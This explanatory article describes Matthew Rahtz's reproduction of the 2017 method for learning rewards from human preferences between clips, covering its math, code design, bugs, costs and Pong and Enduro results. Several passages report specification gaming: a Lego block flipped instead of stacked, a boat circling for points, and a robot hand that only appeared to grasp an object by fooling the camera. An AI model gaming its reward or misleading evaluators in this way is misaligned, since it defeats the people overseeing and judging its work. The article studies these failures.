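# Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"

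## The 2017 method that Rahtz set out to reproduce

In 2018 Matthew Rahtz published working code that reproduces part of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper's method trains an agent, a program that plays a game or moves a simulated robot, using a person's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. Rahtz did the work as a side project over about eight months and wrote about it in an essay, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He was at the Institute of Neuroinformatics of the University of Zürich and ETH Zürich when he co-wrote *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a different way of teaching an agent. He had moved to DeepMind by the time of *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*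 (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which describes training agents on human feedback in 3D worlds. The code and the essay date from the years before the same idea was used to train language models.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, the picture on the screen), takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. This is straightforward in Pong because the game keeps score.

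Elsewhere, somebody has to write the reward, and the agent will maximise whatever they wrote. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that Rahtz co-wrote, collects cases where this went wrong. In one, the designers wanted the agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks. The Lego reward can be fixed by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions. It is much simpler to look at the result and say whether the block is stacked.

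Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. The 2017 method has the person judge a tiny part of the behaviour and trains a second network to provide the rewards in their place for the rest.

### Three processes running at once

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method with two networks, a policy and a reward predictor. The reward predictor estimates how much the person giving feedback would like what the agent is doing. Three processes update the networks.

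1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the predictor's output as the reward. For Atari games the algorithm is advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. For robots it is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
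3. Ordinary supervised learning fits the reward predictor to the preferences collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while the person thinks. Clips go from the agent to the person, preferences go from the person to the predictor, and the predictor's updated parameters go back to the agent. The reward therefore keeps changing while the agent is trying to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which include A2C and TRPO, because they work better when the reward changes.

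The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

Christiano and colleagues also had to remove cues in the environment that revealed the task. If a robot simulation ends when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling matters, so they removed such endings. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

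### From choices to a reward

The person never supplies a number, and a choice covers a whole clip, while the agent needs a reward at every timestep. The link between the two is an assumption about how people choose. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip; the probability that the person prefers a clip then depends exponentially on its total. Writing $\hat r$ for the predicted reward and $\sigma^1, \sigma^2$ for the two segments, with observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$:

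$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. (In the Atari experiments the predictor sees only the last four frames and not the action.)

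Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons collected. For each comparison, let $p$ be the probability that the formula gives to the first clip, and let $y$ be the person's answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, and ½ for a tie. The loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

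Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the left clip and 1 for the right. The predicted probability that the person prefers the left clip is then $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 0.88. If they choose the left clip, the loss is $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13, and the predictor hardly changes. If they choose the right clip, the loss is about 2.13, and training narrows the gap between the two totals and eventually reverses it. The predictor can't tell from a single comparison which moment in a clip led to the preference, so it has to learn this from many comparisons, in which the good moments repeatedly appear in the preferred clips.

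The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards. Since both clips have the same length, adding 5 to every predicted reward would not change that difference, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Doubling every reward would leave the agent's best policy the same, but it can affect how well the algorithm learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the predictions to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation, 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same figure in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, and warned that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of its rewards.

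### What the paper added to the core

The full system trains an ensemble of three reward predictors instead of one. Each is trained on its own random sample of the preferences, drawn with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward is the average of the three normalised outputs, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors. Differences between the outputs are a rough sign that the predictors haven't yet learned what the person wants.

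To choose its questions, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has every predictor forecast the person's answer, and shows the person the pairs on which the forecasts vary most. Because human time is scarce, the aim is to ask the questions whose answers would be most informative, although Christiano and colleagues say the method crudely approximates this.

A network trained on a few thousand examples can memorise them. The method counters this with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. It holds out about 37% of the data for each predictor and adjusts the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The Atari predictor also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation.

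The plain formula gives human error almost no probability when two clips' totals are far apart, but people press the wrong key at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the answer. The paper's model therefore assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10. With the adjustment, neither answer ever has a probability below 5%, so the loss is at most about 3 and a single mistake affects the predictor less.

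Finally, the rate of queries falls during training. In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons come from a policy that acts at random. The predictor trains on them for 200 passes before the agent starts learning, which reduces the risk that the agent learns something from an untrained predictor that it can't unlearn. After $T$ frames the rate is roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(T+5{,}000{,}000)$, so it falls to half its initial value at 5 million frames and a tenth at 45 million. The early comparisons give the predictor a decent start, and the later ones keep it up to date as the agent reaches situations that weren't in the first clips.

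### Results

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure success. The known reward also let them run experiments without collecting human judgments, by using synthetic preferences from a program that compares the true rewards of two clips.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the method close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version, they say that changes in reward scale or a setting of the algorithm may also have contributed. Human labels ranged from half as useful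 as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better.

Atari was harder. The human runs used 5,500 labels on each of seven games. (The paper's text gives the synthetic label counts for Atari as 350, 700 or 1,400, but then discusses results with 3,300, so the first figures appear to have been carried over from the robotics section by mistake.) Synthetic labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. People's labels were mostly as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained by humans failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning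 with A3C, the asynchronous form of A2C, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas random exploration rarely gets past a car. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, is blunter about the failures, saying that the method did not work at all on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

I would not rely heavily on the comparison between human and synthetic labels, because each human-label curve shows a single run, while the synthetic-label curves average five runs for the robotics tasks and three for the Atari games.

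 The human figures show that the method can work with real people, and say little about how reliably.

The method was motivated by tasks that have no built-in reward. With 900 queries, in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for this task by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. With 800 queries, another robot learned to run on one leg. In Enduro, about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. Rahtz later took on the Enduro task with his own labels.

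The method required little human work. In an Atari run with 5,500 labels, a person saw 11,000 clips of 25 timesteps each, about half a percent of the run's 50 million timesteps. Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at roughly $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

However, a person can only compare what the agent does. Ibarz and colleagues found that preferences alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which demand a lot of exploration. Rahtz ran into the same problem in 2019, when he and his co-authors used the 2017 method as a baseline on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. With 15 minutes of human time, the method succeeded in one run out of three. In the other two, the craft never produced clips that would have let the person express a useful preference, and it learned to hover. People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI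 describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

### Which parts mattered

Rahtz reached his own goals without five parts of the method: the ensemble, choosing queries by disagreement, the L2 penalty, the assumption that 10% of answers are random, and the falling rate of queries. The paper's ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, are therefore of some interest. These experiments used synthetic labels, 700 per robotics run and 5,500 per Atari run.

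Choosing queries at random did not reliably hurt performance, and on some tasks it worked better than choosing them by disagreement among the predictors. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped the disagreement method after finding that it did no better than random choice and slowed the predictor's updates. Another ablation replaced the ensemble with a single predictor. This also made the queries random, because disagreement can't be measured with only one predictor, so the test can't separate the benefit of averaging predictions from the benefit of choosing queries.

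Agents performed poorly when all the labels were collected at the start of training. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips don't cover, where the predictor's estimates are unreliable. If those estimates are too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

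On the robotics tasks, comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames, for the same number of comparisons. Comparisons also worked better than numerical scores on these tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

### The code that already existed

A public implementation, rl-teacher, preceded Rahtz's. OpenAI's short release note *Gathering human feedback* introduced it in August 2017. The package contained a reward predictor, example agents and a web page for comparing clips, and was under 1,000 lines of Python excluding the agents. SourcePulse, a directory of open-source projects, lists it under the account "nottombrown", the name in co-author Tom Brown's e-mail address on the 2017 paper. Max Harms wrote substantial portions of the package.

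The instructions for *rl-teacher* cover simulated robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in the paper's robotics experiments. A user first trains an agent on the true reward to check the installation, then on synthetic preferences, and then on the user's own preferences. A separate version by Harms, rl-teacher-atari, covers Atari games, the part of the paper that Rahtz chose to reproduce. It keeps the clips in a sorted tree to rank them more efficiently.

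## How the code learns a reward from comparisons

Rahtz's program has one part for each of the method's three processes: the A2C workers, the preference interface and the reward predictor. The script `run.py` starts and coordinates them. Rahtz adapted the A2C code from Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* advises against writing the algorithm yourself when it is only one component of a larger system. If training fails, you won't know whether the bug is in the algorithm or elsewhere.

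The program works with Pong, Enduro and a simple environment Rahtz wrote, in which the agent has to move a dot to the middle of a square.

### One clip's route through the program

In Enduro, for example, the person wants the agent to stay level with the other cars. The agent drives for a second or two, and the program puts those frames on a queue to the preference interface as a clip. The interface stores the clip, later draws it at random along with another clip, and shows both in one window. A smaller window shows the last full episode so the person can also see how the driving is changing overall.

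The person types L in the terminal if the left clip shows more of the behaviour they want, R if the right one does, and E if the two are equally good. They press enter alone to skip a pair they can't compare. They decide for themselves what counts as better. For the same task, Christiano and colleagues told people to favour clips in which the agent neither passes other cars nor lets them pass, and said that an empty road was also fine.

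With synthetic preferences, a program compares the clips instead of a person. If points are rare, both clips often contain none, and the program records a tie. Ties are still useful because they train the predictor to give both clips the same total reward, though Christiano and colleagues warn that they are less informative if they become too common. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the loss on a tie can't fall below log 2, about 0.69, even when the prediction is perfect. A high average loss may therefore just mean that the game produces many ties.

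The answer and its two clips then go to the reward predictor's process, which trains on most of the answers and holds some back for validation. Changes in the predictor's weights change the reward the agent gets the next time it drives through a similar scene.

### Keeping the processes out of each other's way

The agent produces clips much faster than a person can judge them, and training would keep stopping if the A2C process had to wait for the interface to accept each one. Rahtz therefore let the program discard most clips. The A2C process puts a clip on the queue only if the queue is empty, and otherwise drops it. Between questions, the interface spends half a second taking as many clips as it can get. Most clips made while the person is thinking so never reach the store, but the store keeps receiving samples of the agent's current behaviour.

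Each preference takes a person's time to collect, so the program must not lose any. If the queue is full, the interface waits until there is room for the new preference. In the predictor's process, a background thread constantly moves preferences from the queue to a database, so new ones can arrive while the predictor is training.

The last difficulty is sharing the reward predictor between two processes. The A2C process uses it to compute a reward at every step of the game, while the training process keeps changing its weights. Rahtz used Distributed TensorFlow, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that lets several processes share a model. Each process has its own copy of the reward predictor, and the library automatically copies updates from the training process to the A2C process. With several threads in a single process, which looks simpler, Rahtz found that TensorFlow seemed to let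 only one thread work at a time. He suspected a lock somewhere in the library but didn't have time to track it down.

### The reward predictor

The predictor scores each clip in a pair using the same network weights. A softmax (the exponential formula from the previous section) then turns the two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first clip. Training needs this probability because the data consist of comparisons. To get a reward for the agent, the A2C process runs the agent's frames through the same network and reads the score without applying the softmax.

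Because the weights are shared, a clip should get the same score on the left as on the right. But if dropout switches off different random units for the left and right clips, two identical clips will get different scores. Rahtz made this mistake at first, and he warns in his essay that batch normalisation needs similar care, since its statistics and variables also have to match.

Rahtz was reproducing the small network that Christiano and colleagues describe for Atari. It takes four consecutive greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame of Pong wouldn't show which way the ball is moving. The frames pass through four convolutional layers, each with 16 filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the picture and respond to local patterns. In successive layers, the filters measure 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3 pixels and move in steps of 3, 2, 1 and 1. A fully connected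 layer of 64 units follows, then a single output, the predicted reward for that moment. A clip's score is the sum of these outputs over its 25 timesteps.

If the convolutional layers add no padding at the edges, they shrink the picture from 84×84 to 7×7, and the network has about 65,000 weights. That is far fewer than later reward models have, but a lot for the amount of data. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same network, estimated that human comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They also gave the network the agent's action as an extra input, but it didn't help.

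Like the paper's method, Rahtz's code normalises the raw outputs before passing them to A2C, so the agent learns from how a moment compares with others. Suppose the outputs so far have averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 4, and the target standard deviation is the paper's 0.05. An output of 16 then gives the agent a reward of 0.05, and an output of 8 gives it −0.05. If further training raises every output by 3, the rewards return to their earlier values once the running average catches up.

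Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Rahtz lost a couple of months to bugs in it, and he singles out the running variance as tricky to calculate. Ibarz and colleagues avoided a running estimate by recalculating the mean and standard deviation every 100,000 steps, over all the clips that people had judged.

### The order of training

As in the paper, training starts with 500 initial preferences, followed by 200 epochs (complete passes through the data) of pretraining for the reward predictor, and then joint training. Rahtz's code can also run these stages separately. One mode collects the initial preferences and saves them to disk, another pretrains the predictor on saved preferences, and the main mode can start from a pretrained predictor. This is useful mostly because labelling is the slow part. Someone who has already labelled an Enduro run can reuse those preferences, and Rahtz's example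 command for this pretrains for 10 epochs instead of 200.

### What Rahtz left out

Rahtz had specific reasons for some of his omissions, beyond having reached his goals without the missing parts.

Rahtz used only dropout from the paper's three protections against overfitting. His code supports batch normalisation but leaves it off, and it has no L2 penalty. His command for Pong sets the dropout rate to 0.5, the value in the paper, while the commands for Enduro and the moving dot use the program's default. Adding the L2 penalty would have taken more work than choosing a fixed setting, because its weight changes during training in the version that Ibarz and colleagues describe. The weight starts at 0.0001 and rises or falls by 0.1% per training step whenever the validation loss is outside its target range, so it takes about 700 steps to double.

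Overfitting was a reasonable concern in the paper, because its predictor trained on the same answers repeatedly. It processed about one label for every ten timesteps of play, looping over a buffer of the latest 3,000. Over 50 million timesteps, that is about 5 million labels, or well over a thousand passes through the buffer. Rahtz's runs were shorter (20 million timesteps for Pong), which left less time for overfitting, so his success with dropout alone doesn't show that a full-length run could do without the paper's other measures against it.

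He also requested preferences at a constant rate, whereas Christiano and colleagues gradually reduced it. Over a run of 50 million frames, their schedule puts roughly 30% of the later questions in the first tenth of training, compared with 10% at a constant rate. The difference may not have mattered for Enduro, because they lowered the rate only once every 5 million frames. Their run on staying level with other cars lasted about 4 million, so it would have ended before the first reduction. With human labels, their schedule was only approximate because the contractors worked at uneven speeds.

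Rahtz chose clips at random because his early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed this way than with pairs on which several predictors disagreed. He wasn't sure why. He thought the most uncertain clips might tend to be strange ones, so that too many of the person's answers were about rare events and too few about ordinary play. He also thought the uncertainty might be calculated wrongly.

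There is more than one way to do that calculation. The *preference comparisons* module in imitation, an open-source Python library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, lets the user measure disagreement on the difference in scores, the predicted probability, or the predicted choice. These measures can give quite different results. If one predictor puts the left clip ahead by 4 points and another by 8, their score differences are far apart, but their probabilities are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.9997, and both predict the same choice.

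Random selection removes the main use for an ensemble, and Rahtz always trained a single predictor, although his code supports several. Using one predictor loses the benefit of averaging as well. Ibarz and colleagues also chose clips at random and used a single predictor on nine Atari games, so neither choice seems peculiar to Rahtz's simpler tasks.

Rahtz also put a time limit on Enduro so that the weather never changes. His version of the task is easier than the original because it leaves out the background changes that had confused the paper's agent.

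### Does it matter if people sometimes answer at random?

Finally, the code omits the paper's assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Rahtz used a plain softmax because he couldn't see how to implement the assumption in a way that would affect the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. He later added a reference to a discussion of the question in issue 8 on the project's page. The refactored version from UC Berkeley still has his original remark without the reference.

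The assumption does affect the gradients. Let $d$ be the score of the clip that the person chose minus the score of the other clip. The plain softmax gives that choice the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Now suppose that the person answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer lands on the recorded choice half the time, so the probability of that choice becomes $0.9P + 0.05$. This is the form that Ibarz and colleagues give, and they put it inside the logarithm:

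$$L = -\log(0.9P + 0.05)$$

Differentiating both losses with respect to $d$, and using $dP/dd = P(1-P)$, gives

$$\text{plain: } -(1-P) \qquad\qquad \text{adjusted: } -(1-P)\cdot\frac{0.9P}{0.9P+0.05}$$

The adjusted gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by a fraction. By Bayes' rule, this fraction is the probability that the person really judged the clips, given their answer. It is close to 1 when the answer is plausible according to the predictor, so the gradient barely changes. It falls toward 0 when the predictor gives the answer a very low probability, so an answer that is probably a slip has little effect on training.

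| Chosen clip's score minus the other's | Size of gradient, plain softmax | Size of gradient, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

If a person means to press L but presses R, and the predictor scores the right clip 5 points below the left, the plain softmax gives a gradient on the scores of 0.99, almost the largest possible. With the adjustment, the gradient is about 0.11. The adjusted gradient is largest, at about 0.63, when the chosen clip is about 1.5 points behind. Beyond that, it shrinks as the gap widens, so more surprising answers have less influence.

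Allowing for random answers has no useful effect if the code averages the losses instead of the probabilities. The result is 90% of the ordinary loss plus 10% of a constant, log 2. The constant drops out of the gradient, which shrinks by a tenth for every answer, right or wrong. Optimisers such as Adam adjust their steps to the typical size of the gradients, so even that difference would mostly vanish. The random answers have to be included in the probability before taking the logarithm. The imitation library does this, with a setting for the share of random answers. The setting defaults to zero, which gives the same plain softmax that Rahtz used.

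The adjustment also weakens the effect of correct answers when the predictor is badly wrong, as it may be in a situation it hasn't met before. An error of 0.4 per timestep adds up to 10 points over a 25-step clip, and a single correct answer then has almost no effect. The predictor would have to learn from less extreme comparisons first. The plain softmax corrects such errors faster, but it reacts just as strongly to a mistyped key.

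Rahtz trained two of his three tasks, the moving dot and Pong, on synthetic preferences, which always agree with the true reward and so need no correction. Only Enduro used human answers. Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human labellers. The paper's assumption corresponds to a 5% mistake rate, since half of all random answers are right by chance. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at the rates they had measured to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Their predictor included the adjustment, so those tests don't show how well a plain softmax like Rahtz's copes with the same mistakes.

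## Getting it to work: failures, cost and results

Getting the program to train on the moving dot, which Rahtz had designed to be easy, took him four times as long as writing the first implementation.

### Bugs that accuracy didn't reveal

The agents in Rahtz's first version didn't learn, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. The policy and the reward predictor both take the game's frames as input, but he had forgotten to normalise the pixels for the predictor. The code that normalised the predicted rewards also had a bug. The predictor's accuracy on preferences looked fine, so he didn't examine the rewards themselves for a long time.

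Rahtz found the clue in the moving-dot environment, where training went much better when he used the difference between frames as the input. He was tempted to just keep the change, but he couldn't see why it should matter so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from another removes the background, because everything that hasn't moved becomes zero. If an unchanging background was hurting training, the pixel values were probably on the wrong scale.

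While tidying up the code at the end, Rahtz found that dropout differed between the two clips in a pair. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same as before. Rahtz gives no explanation. One guess is that separate dropout may have acted as extra regularisation by adding noise to the difference between the two scores.

Another bug, unrelated to the predictor, was in the multithreading. Rahtz missed it for several months because he ignored a slight drop in frames per second that had no obvious cause.

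None of these bugs produced an error message. Joshua Achiam wrote in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (2018), a guide for newcomers on OpenAI's website, that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently". The program runs, but the agent never learns the task.

The predictor's accuracy is a weak test of its reward, though it is a natural number to watch because the predictor is trained to predict preferences. A prediction counts as correct if the preferred clip has the higher total reward, regardless of the size of the gap or how the reward is spread over the clip's 25 timesteps. The agent's training depends on both. Suppose the dot reaches the middle at step 20 of a clip. One predictor puts all its reward on step 20, and another puts the same amount on step 3, when the dot is still far away. Both rank the clip above one in which nothing happens, but the second rewards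 the wrong actions.

Measuring accuracy could not have revealed the bug in reward normalisation, because the program predicts preferences from the raw scores and normalises the scores only afterwards, for the agent.

A learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still be useless for training an agent, even when the code has no bugs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for three simulated robot-arm tasks on about 52,000 synthetic preferences each. The rewards ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly. Agents trained on them succeeded 10% of the time at reaching a target (83% with the true reward), 60% at feeding a patient (99%) and 1% at scratching an itch (97%). In the feeding task, nearly all the example clips showed the spoon approaching from the front. The learned reward therefore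 favoured moving it further in the same direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head. These preferences all came from a fixed set of clips. Rahtz kept asking for new preferences during training, which gives the person a chance to mark such behaviour down.

The same problem occurs with language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved for a simplified policy that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives almost equal rewards to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those rewards, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the bound tenfold. In experiments reported in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, accuracy helped identify the weak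 ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models.

### Fewer runs and more thought

Rahtz was used to programming problems where he could try a fix and see the result within minutes, so it made sense to test the first idea that came to mind. When each run takes 10 hours, testing a handful of guesses this way uses up a week. He found this approach especially tempting because the reproduction was a side project. He had an hour to work each day and felt he had to spend it getting that day's run started.

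Rahtz became much more productive when he ran fewer experiments and thought longer about each. Before starting a run, he listed the possible causes of the problem, considered how well each fit the evidence so far, and worked out what further evidence would distinguish them. Sometimes he spent several days on this without running anything.

This only works with good notes, because the relevant observations can be weeks apart. Rahtz's log had four parts:

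1. The specific output he was working on.
2. His thoughts about the problem and what to try next.
3. The runs in progress, each with the question it should answer.
4. The results of finished runs, sorted by type, for example by environment.

He also came to record as many measurements as possible in each run, such as the speed of every queue, the time each batch took and the memory each component used. A step that gets slower and slower may be a sign of a memory leak. For the policy, he found it particularly useful to track entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. He could see from it whether training was making progress much sooner than from the score per episode, because an agent can start to favour some actions well before it wins any points. Rahtz admits that his advice to measure everything comes partly from hindsight, since he now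 knows which measurements would have helped.

His last habit was to predict failures. Before a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined coming back to a failed run, asked what had probably gone wrong, and fixed that first. He repeated this until a failure would really have surprised him. Five minutes of this can prevent a wasted night, but he only started experimenting with it towards the end of the project.

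Achiam recommends shortening the delay by debugging on tasks so simple that an experiment takes less than five minutes. Rahtz used the moving-dot task for this, but even that took about an hour to train on a machine with a GPU. Making his own task also introduced more possible sources of error. He warns that the rewards in a home-made environment may not carry enough information to solve it, or may depend on the agent's current action, which is a problem here because his reward predictor receives only the frames. He advises first checking that a standard algorithm can learn the task from its true reward.

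### What it cost

Rahtz planned for the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. He had underestimated how long the stages would take, but much of the delay came from other things in his life. He used three computing providers.

| Provider | GPU time | CPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 hours | 7,700 core-hours | $650 |
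| FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning | 292 hours | none listed | $200 |
| His university's cluster | none | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores | free to him |

The total of about $850 horrified Rahtz, and it excludes the 1,500 hours he used on his university's cluster. At 4 to 16 cores, those come to between 6,000 and 24,000 core-hours, so the university may have provided more CPU time than he paid for. He also seems to have got some of the FloydHub time cheaply, since 292 hours would have cost about $350 at the $1.20 an hour he quotes for a GPU machine.

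Christiano and colleagues budgeted $25 for an Atari run, which took a day on a machine with 16 CPUs and one GPU. Rahtz's bill would have paid for 34 runs at that price. The $25 covers one run with a finished system, but Rahtz also had to pay for all the runs that failed while he was building his.

He also had to pay for repeated runs. Near the end, when he thought everything basically worked, he started writing tests of the whole program and couldn't get the moving dot to train. He went back to the settings that had worked before and ran three copies, but only one succeeded.

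With odds like that, single runs are almost useless for comparing two versions of a program. If both versions succeed one time in three, there is a 44% chance that one run of each will give one success and one failure, making one version look better. Even three runs will all fail 30% of the time, whereas ten will all fail less than 2% of the time. Achiam recommends at least three seeds and preferably ten or more. The problem was common in the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed how much reported results varied and argued that, without better reporting, it was hard to tell whether a claimed improvement was meaningful.

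This casts some doubt on two of Rahtz's own findings, which may be partly due to chance. He doesn't say how many runs he made before and after correcting the dropout mistake, or how many early experiments led him to choose clips at random.

For Pong, Rahtz estimated 10 hours of training with 16 workers, or 160 hours of CPU time. Three seeds take 480 CPU hours, or 20 days. He put the cost on an 8-core machine at $5 a run, or $15 to test each idea with three seeds. If the 16 workers kept 16 cores busy, a run would take twice as long on 8 cores and cost $10.

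### The three results

The easiest task was the moving dot. Using synthetic preferences, the agent took 150,000 timesteps to learn to bring the dot to the middle of the square. Rahtz's command for this sets the entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to keep trying different actions, to 0.02, twice the value in the paper's Atari experiments.

Rahtz also used synthetic preferences for Pong. Training ran for 20 million timesteps on 16 copies of the game and took about 13 hours on a 16-core machine without a GPU. This was somewhat longer than the estimate in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. The essay mentions Pong agents that beat the computer every time.

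Training on Enduro with a human teacher took about two and a half hours on an 8-core machine with a GPU. In the first hour, the person made 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy, at about seven seconds each. Pretraining the reward predictor took half an hour. In the last hour, the agent trained while the person continued comparing clips, and it learned to stay alongside other cars. If the person kept up the same pace, they made about 1,000 comparisons in total, close to the roughly 1,300 that Christiano and colleagues used for the same behaviour. With saved preferences, the whole process takes about half an hour.

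Rahtz reproduced a small part of the paper: one of its seven Atari games (Pong), one of its three new behaviours, and none of its eight robotics tasks. Pong was one of the games on which synthetic labels had worked best. He didn't attempt Breakout or Qbert, where the original method had performed poorly, or train Pong on human preferences.

Rahtz published training graphs, a video and records of his runs, which are good evidence that the program can work. He gives no table of scores averaged over many seeds and no success rate for the final settings, so readers can't tell how often it works. Enduro is the hardest result to judge. The game has no score for staying level with other cars, so the evidence is how the driving looks.

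### Had the Enduro predictor learned the task or memorised it?

Rahtz himself also wasn't sure whether the predictor in Enduro had learned what staying level looks like or had just memorised which positions the person liked, because by the end of training the person has compared clips covering nearly every position a car can take on the track. The weather in his version of the game is fixed, which removes an obvious test of whether the predictor can cope with something new.

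He suggested testing this with a much simpler predictor. It would rank the clips directly from the preferences, then reward the agent according to the rank of the stored clip that looked most like the agent's current situation. If that worked as well on Enduro, a neural network's ability to generalise would explain little of the success. He also suggested randomly changing the colours of the frames during training, to see whether the predictor would then be less influenced by the background.

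Ibarz and colleagues have some relevant evidence from ordinary Enduro, where the aim is to pass cars. They added up the learned reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and compared it with the true reward. The two agreed well, especially over the longer stretches, whether the preferences came from people or from a program. However, they made the comparison on play by trained agents, and a predictor's training data includes a lot of that kind of play.

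A harder test is to freeze the learned reward and use it to train a new agent from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using synthetic preferences and a simulated running robot. The more the original agents trained between rounds of questions, the better they ran, and the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that most of the preferences then covered good running, so the reward gave a beginner little guidance. In a simpler world with two rooms, some new agents trained with a single reward predictor got almost no reward. An ensemble of five predictors removed these failures but hardly affected the original agents.

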